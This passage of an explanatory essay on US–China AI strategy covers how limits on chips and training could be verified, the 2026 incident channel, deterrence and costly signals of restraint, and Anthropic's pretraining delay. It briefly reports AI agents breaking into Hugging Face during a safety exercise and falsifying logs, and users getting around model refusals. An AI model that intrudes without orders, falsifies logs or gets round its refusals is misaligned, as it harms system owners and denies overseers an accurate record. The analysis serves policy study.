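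This result depends on the value of racing alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50% sure of its rival's restraint. If it were more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough, and verification would have to come with penalties. Katzke and Futerman keep the value low because they expect a race to bring war, loss of control of the AI, or the end of democracy even for the winner. A leader who doubted those dangers would need much better evidence of a rival's restraint. Roussel and colleagues, whose model builds on theirs, acknowledge that a lack of verification could prevent a pause that would benefit both states.

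Vaynman and Volpe disagree with Katzke and Futerman less than they seem to, because the first pair write about AI in thousands of military systems and the second about one enormous project. Inspectors could detect a project large enough to build superintelligence, but they probably couldn't tell whether that was its purpose, because companies already train commercial models in the largest data centres. A verifiable ban would therefore also have to limit very large commercial projects.

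Coe and Vaynman mention a similar choice that the great powers faced between the world wars. These countries could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that nobody had to work out which were for the army. Such a ban would have been easy to verify but would have badly hurt their economies. A limit on the size of AI training runs would do less damage, though the damage would grow as more of the economy came to depend on the best models.

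### What inspectors could measure

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check. No equivalent test for AI reveals harmful behaviour in advance. Researchers are studying what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Most verification proposals therefore focus on hardware, which is easier to measure.

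**Chip registries.** A registry would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip, starting at the few factories that make them. Inspectors could check a random sample. If 1% of a state's registered chips were missing, a check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. In a stock of a million chips, 1% would be 10,000, roughly the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect. A registry would miss smuggled chips, chips from undeclared factories and many chips sold before it began, and it would not show what any chip was doing. States could build a registry with existing technology, but no international one exists. Epoch AI's estimates, which trace most chips to a company, are a partial substitute.

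Inspectors could visit data centres to count the chips and examine the cables between them. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, whereas small groups of chips can answer users' questions separately. An agreement could therefore allow a large data centre but limit the connections between its groups of chips. Inspectors would not see undeclared sites, and engineers might reconnect the chips after an inspection. The inspections would need only ordinary tools, but they would also need political agreement, and no treaty gives the United States and China the right to inspect each other's AI data centres.

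**Power monitoring.** Satellites can already find large data centres from their cooling equipment and power supply. Outsiders can do this without permission, and it is the most mature of these methods. Meters inside a site would show how hard its computers were working. Training can also cause distinctive swings in power use, because thousands of chips start and stop work together, but an operator can smooth these swings with batteries, so the swings are only a clue. Inferring what a data centre is computing from its electricity use alone is much less reliable than finding the site.

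A chip could report its location or keep a record of its use. One way to check location is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a signal from a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than about 150 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates location from such delays. Systems that would record a chip's work, or stop it from joining a banned training run, are still at the research stage.

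These mechanisms have to withstand an owner who can open the machine. In October 2025 American researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. The keys also let them bypass similar protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Tamper-proof cases and surprise inspections would make such attacks harder. Buyers also fear that a chip that reports to someone else might spy on them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. The company denied building any.

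Inspectors could check how a model was trained if the developer kept a record of each training run, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals. They would pick some intervals at random, repeat those parts of the training and see whether they got the same model. They could do this in a sealed facility so that the model did not leave the country. They could also rerun a sample of a model's answers to confirm that a data centre was running the declared model. These checks could reveal false records, but not work done on hidden chips. Researchers have tried parts of this approach on a small scale, but nobody has shown that it works against a state determined to cheat.

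Even an accurate record would not show what a model could do. Inspectors could test it for dangerous abilities, but they might ask the wrong questions, or the developer could add new tools later. The inspecting state would also learn a great deal about its rival's best model from the tests, which brings back the trade-off between verification and secrecy.

The methods work better together. Inspectors can use a registry to learn how many chips to look for, power use to help find undeclared sites, and training records to help explain what the declared chips did. If two independent checks each had a 60% chance of catching a secret project, together they would have an 84% chance. Real checks may not be independent, however, because a project that used smuggled chips could escape the registry, the inspections and the training records.

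### Copies, smaller projects and changes of use

Even if every verification method worked as intended, a state could hand over a model for destruction and keep a copy on a hard drive. Inspectors can confirm that a particular computer no longer holds the weights, but they cannot prove that no other copy exists. With nuclear material, they can at least compare what a plant produced with what remains.

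Verifying limits on chips could restrict how widely a state uses a banned model it has copied, but it would not show that the state has no copy. About 25 Nvidia H100 chips have enough memory to run the two-terabyte model described earlier, and satellites could not find a cluster that small. Running millions of copies to do research or manage an army would take far more chips. Verification might therefore be enough to prevent a rapid military build-up, but it would do little to prevent one team of hackers from using a banned model.

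Smaller training runs are a growing problem for verification. Katzke and Futerman concede that superintelligence would be harder to control if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power. As shown earlier, computing needs could fall enough within a few years that satellites could no longer find a project they can easily find today. Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold above which a state had to declare its computing power, but each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary companies under inspection and expose more unrelated secrets. Katzke and Futerman's large, separate project would then gradually move into Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

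A state could also pass an inspection and then change how it uses a permitted system. Britain worried in the 1920s that airliners could become bombers at the start of a war. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to shorten such conversions from months to hours, because engineers can retrain a model without rebuilding the machine it controls. Annual visits would be of little use, so inspectors would need to monitor continuously, and even then they might get very little warning.

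These weaknesses affect some agreements more than others. A limit on giant new data centres gives a rival months or years of warning of a breach, because data centres take time to build. A ban on using existing computers for a particular kind of research might give only days. Promises about how a state will use its AI are even harder to check, since a banned use may look like a permitted one until it does harm.

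### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments have not yet reached the point of choosing among these methods. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments, except that the American one uses Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". The two governments planned their next exchange for November.

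They did not agree to limit training, chips or models, or to admit inspectors. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed an American lead of at least a year and said he did not want to open the technology to China. A lead that long would also weaken the case for Vaynman and Volpe's cartel, which assumes that the major powers reach important milestones at about the same time.

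The incident channel could still prevent mistaken retaliation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that one government might warn the other when an AI agent breaks into foreign computers without anyone having ordered it to. In one such case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in. Triolo says each country would first need to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. A warning would also help only if the receiving government believed it, and a state that had ordered an attack could call it an accident.

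Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military operations on its own. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Xi had said much the same in September. After the November meeting, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

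Neither the United States nor China has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would have to define "major operation" and decide how much a human must do. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision, but a foreign government could not easily tell whether that officer had considered the list or even existed. To find out, it would probably need to see the records of the other side's command systems, which both countries would be very reluctant to show an inspector.

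Bessent said the agreement would not affect competition over AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department took steps to tighten limits on advanced chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Triolo thinks the incident channel could remain useful even when relations are tense, but that its survival will depend on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information they share.

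## How can the state that leads in AI avoid being attacked?

Limits on AI are hard to verify, and the United States and China have not agreed on any. The state that leads in AI therefore has to rely mostly on its own choices to make an attack less likely. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller groups these choices into protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation for attacks on them, and reassuring rivals. He writes mainly about the United States, but notes that China will also want to deter an American attack.

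### Protect, threaten or reassure

Different targets need different protection. Interceptors and thick walls can protect a data centre from missiles, but not its software from hackers or its researchers from assassins and bribes. A government can also hide sites, build decoys, or spread the work across enough places, including allied countries, that losing one would not be crippling. But an attacker can still look for whatever the government left unprotected. Companies may also resist duplicate sites and security checks, which make research less efficient.

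Mueller also counts a first strike on a rival's means of attack as a form of protection. If the United States or China struck the other this way, it could start the war that the attacking government wanted to avoid.

Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter an attack, because a state that is losing the race might willingly lose its own data centres to destroy the leader's. The leader therefore has to threaten something its rival values more. American and Chinese nuclear and conventional forces probably already deter a large missile attack, but not the corruption of a training run. Placing data centres near cities could make escalation look more likely, because an attack would kill civilians. MAIM's supporters recommend building them away from cities for that reason.

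The United States could reassure China through joint research by American and Chinese companies or more openness about AI projects. Even an allied project that excluded China might calm Chinese leaders if they expected the allies to restrain the United States. Mueller advises offering benefits that continue only while the rival behaves well. Online access to an American model fits this advice better than a copy of its weights, which the rival could keep after breaking the deal.

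### Where the approaches conflict

The leading state can't get the full benefit of all three approaches at once. Hardening data centres removes the vulnerability that might have reassured a rival. Sharing technology reduces suspicion but can help the rival attack. The forces a state needs for retaliation may look like preparation for a first strike.

Vulnerability is also an unreliable way to reassure rivals. It works only if they believe they could hurt the United States badly enough to stop it from misusing its AI. Unlike a few nuclear warheads, attacks on a few data centres might not do enough damage. The American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies, so the government would struggle to make it vulnerable enough even if it wanted to.

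Some measures help one approach without undermining the others. A spare power supply for a data centre or a better ability to trace attacks threatens nobody. Hiding a data centre is more likely to alarm rivals than reassure them, because a rival that discovers it may suspect a secret project.

Mueller also recommends that the leader talk to its rival about shared risks and avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its armed forces. Donald Trump did the opposite when he declared that whoever wins AI wins. Mueller concedes that the government has little influence here compared with companies that promise dramatic results to attract investors. He also warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences pay more attention to a state's actions than to its statements.

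### Four ways to pay for a promise

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, examines how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy. Under this strategy, the United States could keep developing AI, but it would have to overcome the commitment problem.

One option is to send a costly signal, an action whose cost makes a promise more believable. Patell and Guest consider four kinds, which differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does later.

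| Signal | When does the state pay? | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending on research into making AI models follow that rule |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | A commitment to fund that research every year |
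| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | AI chips placed in a foreign country that can seize them if the United States breaks its word |

Suppose each side would lose 20 arbitrary units in a war today. An aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating its rival later, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to prevent the war, while an aggressive one would accept up to 120 because peace also gives it the chance to dominate later. An aggressive government would accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing when the government accepts one. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Sunk costs can work better for threats, because a state that mobilises its army may show that it cares more about the dispute than a bluffing state would.

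Tying hands instead changes what the government will want to do later. If the penalty for breaking the promise would be at least 100, even an aggressive government would keep it, so the rival can rely on the promise without knowing which kind of government it faces.

It is hard to see where such a large penalty would come from. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to China and won. Delaney argued that other countries could do little to punish a dominant state. The United States would lose something by ruling over hostile countries instead of prospering among friendly ones, but Patell and Guest think this loss is probably too small to make the promise credible by itself.

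A reducible cost does not depend on voters or foreign opinion. If the United States handed over assets worth 100 and got them back only by showing restraint, it would gain nothing by dominating its rival. But in Patell and Guest's model, it would also lose the assets if the rival attacked anyway.

### Penalties that shrink and leaders who change

A penalty that is large enough today could become too small as AI expands the economy. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a deposit worth 5% of a year's output today would be worth only 0.5% by the time the United States was strong enough to dominate its rivals, and the gains from domination might have grown. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using something that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government willing to conquer its rivals would probably accept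 losing the artefacts.

Intentions can change too. The leaders who make a promise may have left office by the time their country could gain from breaking it, and those who remain may want different things once domination is possible. No government has ever had that much power over its rivals, so a government's past behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do with such power.

Patell and Guest express this as a simple condition. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, c the rival's loss from fighting now, and V its loss if it is dominated later. The rival holds back only if

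p ≤ c / V

If c is 20 and V is 100, the rival attacks when it puts the chance of such a change above 20%, even if it is certain that today's leaders are sincere. If the rival would lose 50 in a war, it tolerates a chance of up to 50%. The leading state therefore has to provide less reassurance when its rival would lose more from war.

### Removing the option to attack

The United States could try to make it impossible, or nearly impossible, to use its AI to dominate other countries. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons or running devastating cyberattacks, or systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them for conquest, even when the government asks.

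Developers cannot yet reliably remove a model's dangerous abilities or make it refuse harmful requests. Dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of general improvement, so developers would have to find them and then remove them. Users can often get around a model's refusals, as Chinese hackers did with Claude. Anyone with the model's weights can also remove its refusals cheaply by training it further. A rival would need evidence that the United States had not removed the refusals and had no secret model without the restrictions.

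A model that refused to design weapons might still invent a manufacturing method that made weapons much cheaper. To prevent this, developers would have to restrict much useful research. The model might also help build a successor without the same limits. A guarantee would therefore require each generation of models to refuse to build an unrestricted successor, but Patell and Guest warn that this could make AI systems harder to correct if their goals turned out to be harmful or badly chosen.

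### What a government could do now

Other measures need no technical breakthrough. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The president could appoint military leaders who have been cautious about using force. Regular talks would show whether rivals believed American promises, and could update them as American leaders changed. Patell and Guest don't expect any one of these measures to be enough, but think several together might be.

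They also suggest giving Congress more control over secret weapons and the use of force. The defence secretary can limit what Congress learns about some of the Pentagon's most secret programmes. Congress could forbid this for weapons that AI helped to create, and require the president to consult it before attacking another country. Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-run first strike might take hours and involve no soldiers.

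A rule requiring the president to consult Congress would make it harder for a president to order a sudden attack alone. It would reassure China only if Chinese leaders expected Congress to be more cautious than the president. New rules for AI-designed weapons could alarm rivals, who might infer that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

### More speculative mechanisms

Patell and Guest describe three stronger mechanisms, but think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today and are not sure it should.

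In an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold American assets and return them only if the United States kept its promise. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break the promise. Chips avoid this problem because they could stay abroad indefinitely while Americans used them over the internet. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy them. This would give rivals some leverage without leaving every American data centre open to sabotage. But the United States might seize the chips first, and the chips would be exposed to other countries' wars, as Amazon's data centres in the Gulf were in 2026.

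**Active shields** are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or that stop working outside a permitted area. Checking a missile's location is simpler than automatically determining who started a war. Rivals would still need to know that most of the American arsenal had such limits and that nobody could remove them. A missile that can't enter Chinese airspace also can't retaliate against China, so location limits would weaken deterrence by punishment.

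Under automatic degradation, a system that detected an American first strike would damage or lock important American assets, for example by cutting power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran also had a partly automatic penalty, since a complaint would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. A false alarm would do far more harm than it would have under the Iran agreement, and an enemy might fake evidence of a first strike to disable American forces before attacking.

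### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States will find it hard to make its restraint credible if rivals are sure that it will gain a decisive strategic advantage and will want to use that advantage against them. Convincing them might then require both major policy changes and technical breakthroughs. It is easier if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would abuse it.

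Extending their formula shows why. Suppose the rival thinks there is a probability a that the United States will gain the advantage. If the rival expects to lose nothing if the United States does not gain it, the rival will not attack as long as a × p is no greater than c / V, which was 20% in the example.

| Rival's estimate that the United States will gain the advantage (a) | Highest chance of American aggression it will tolerate (p) |
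|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 20% or less | Any |

A rival in the third row needs only slight reassurance, which diplomacy and a few new laws might provide. But its estimate could rise as AI improves. If that estimate rose from 25% to 50% while the rival put the chance of aggression at 60%, the rival would switch from holding back to attacking, even though the United States had broken no promise. The same measures may therefore be too weak a year later.

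Rivals may also expect an American advantage to be temporary, in which case restraint has to last only until they catch up. One risk of this strategy is that once the United States can make binding promises about AI, rivals may demand further ones that it has good reason to refuse. Patell and Guest argue that governments should compare restraint with other ways to prevent a war, not that it is the best way.

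### Preparing for the worst

Two RAND proposals from 2026 put more weight on making the United States hard to defeat. In the AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller want the country to strengthen its AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter new military uses of AI by its adversaries. They were inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy aims to avoid disaster and keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, rather than to win or slow the race to AGI.

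This could make war less likely, because a rival has less reason to attack an industry that can recover quickly, and the United States has less reason to attack a rival whose AI it can withstand. But the strategy does less to ease a rival's fear of being dominated, since it also aims to avoid disrupting American progress. It might need to be combined with the kind of restraint that Patell and Guest describe.

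Mazarr does combine them in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its whole society for attacks and accidents. He considers this preparation the most important part. It includes better cybersecurity, protection for power and water supplies, and practice working without systems that have failed.

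Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his view, peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, not on constant threats to strike first. He wants countries to be able to absorb an AI-enabled attack and still retaliate, so that nobody expects to gain by launching one. He also doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

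His proposal depends on AI advancing in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Neither country would then face a moment when it had to attack or accept defeat. The greater danger would be a series of separate incidents, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escaped control. In February 2026 he thought the first of these might come within months, and later that year AI agents broke into Hugging Face without orders. Preparing for such incidents would be useful whether a government, a terrorist or an accident caused them. But if a single breakthrough changed the balance of power within weeks, preparations that took years might come too late.

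Parts of Mazarr's plan also conflict. He would hide some AI facilities while offering China more openness, and a government that was also trying to keep up in AI could see his goal of doing so as racing. He admits that trust is too low for mutual promises to solve the problem alone. Those promises concern attacks on AI programmes, so a rival would need separate reassurance about how the United States would use its AI afterwards. Mazarr suggests that the United States show restraint in using new AI capabilities, which is close to Patell and Guest's approach.

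### What Anthropic's delay tells a foreign government

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first, very large stage of building a model, for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work.

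Amodei was addressing American lawmakers and other AI companies, but foreign governments can draw their own conclusions. In Patell and Guest's terms, the delay is a sunk cost, because Anthropic cannot recover the time whether or not it later shows restraint. An aggressive state might accept a similar delay to avoid being attacked.

The United States as a whole also appears to lose little from the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and said that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the whole American industry had stopped for six weeks, it would have lost between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But only one company delayed pretraining, and its smaller-scale research continues. Google had released four new models since mid-October. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We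 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to pause frontier AI research together for a time, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. That preference may make the group quicker to see the limits of one company's delay. But its estimate concerns when anyone will have the dangerous capabilities, which is the date that matters most to a foreign government. A few days would not give a rival much time to catch up, build defences or negotiate.

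A foreign government would also struggle to check that the delay took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. There is some reason to believe the company, because its filing for investors on 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and lying in such a document carries legal risk. That risk works a little like tying hands, but it applies to false statements to investors, not to a decision to resume training, so Anthropic still decides when the delay ends.

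Anthropic also cannot make promises for the American government, which would decide whether to use AI against a rival. Trump rejected a slowdown when Amodei called for one in September. A Chinese official might still see the company and the state as closely linked. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, as a sign of American state power. An official who saw Anthropic the same way might take the delay as weak evidence of American caution, but would probably give more weight to Trump's refusal.

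The reasons for the delay could even make China more worried. If China expected to catch up by stealing American models, better protection for model weights would give it less hope of doing so. Amodei also warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without human help. He meant this as an argument for slowing down, but a rival could take it as a sign that it had little time left to act.

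In his September plan, Amodei wanted international coordination eventually, but he also wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and opposed any slowdown that let Beijing overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. To Beijing, a plan that slows American companies a little while denying China chips may look more like preventive action than restraint.

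The delay does show that a leading company can postpone an important project while its competitors carry on. Foreign governments could learn more from it if outsiders could confirm it. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and report whether the companies keep their commitments. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their letter, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

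Amodei also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one. A law would cover Anthropic's American competitors and would be harder to abandon than one company's policy. China would still need evidence that companies were obeying the law and that the American government had no secret project.
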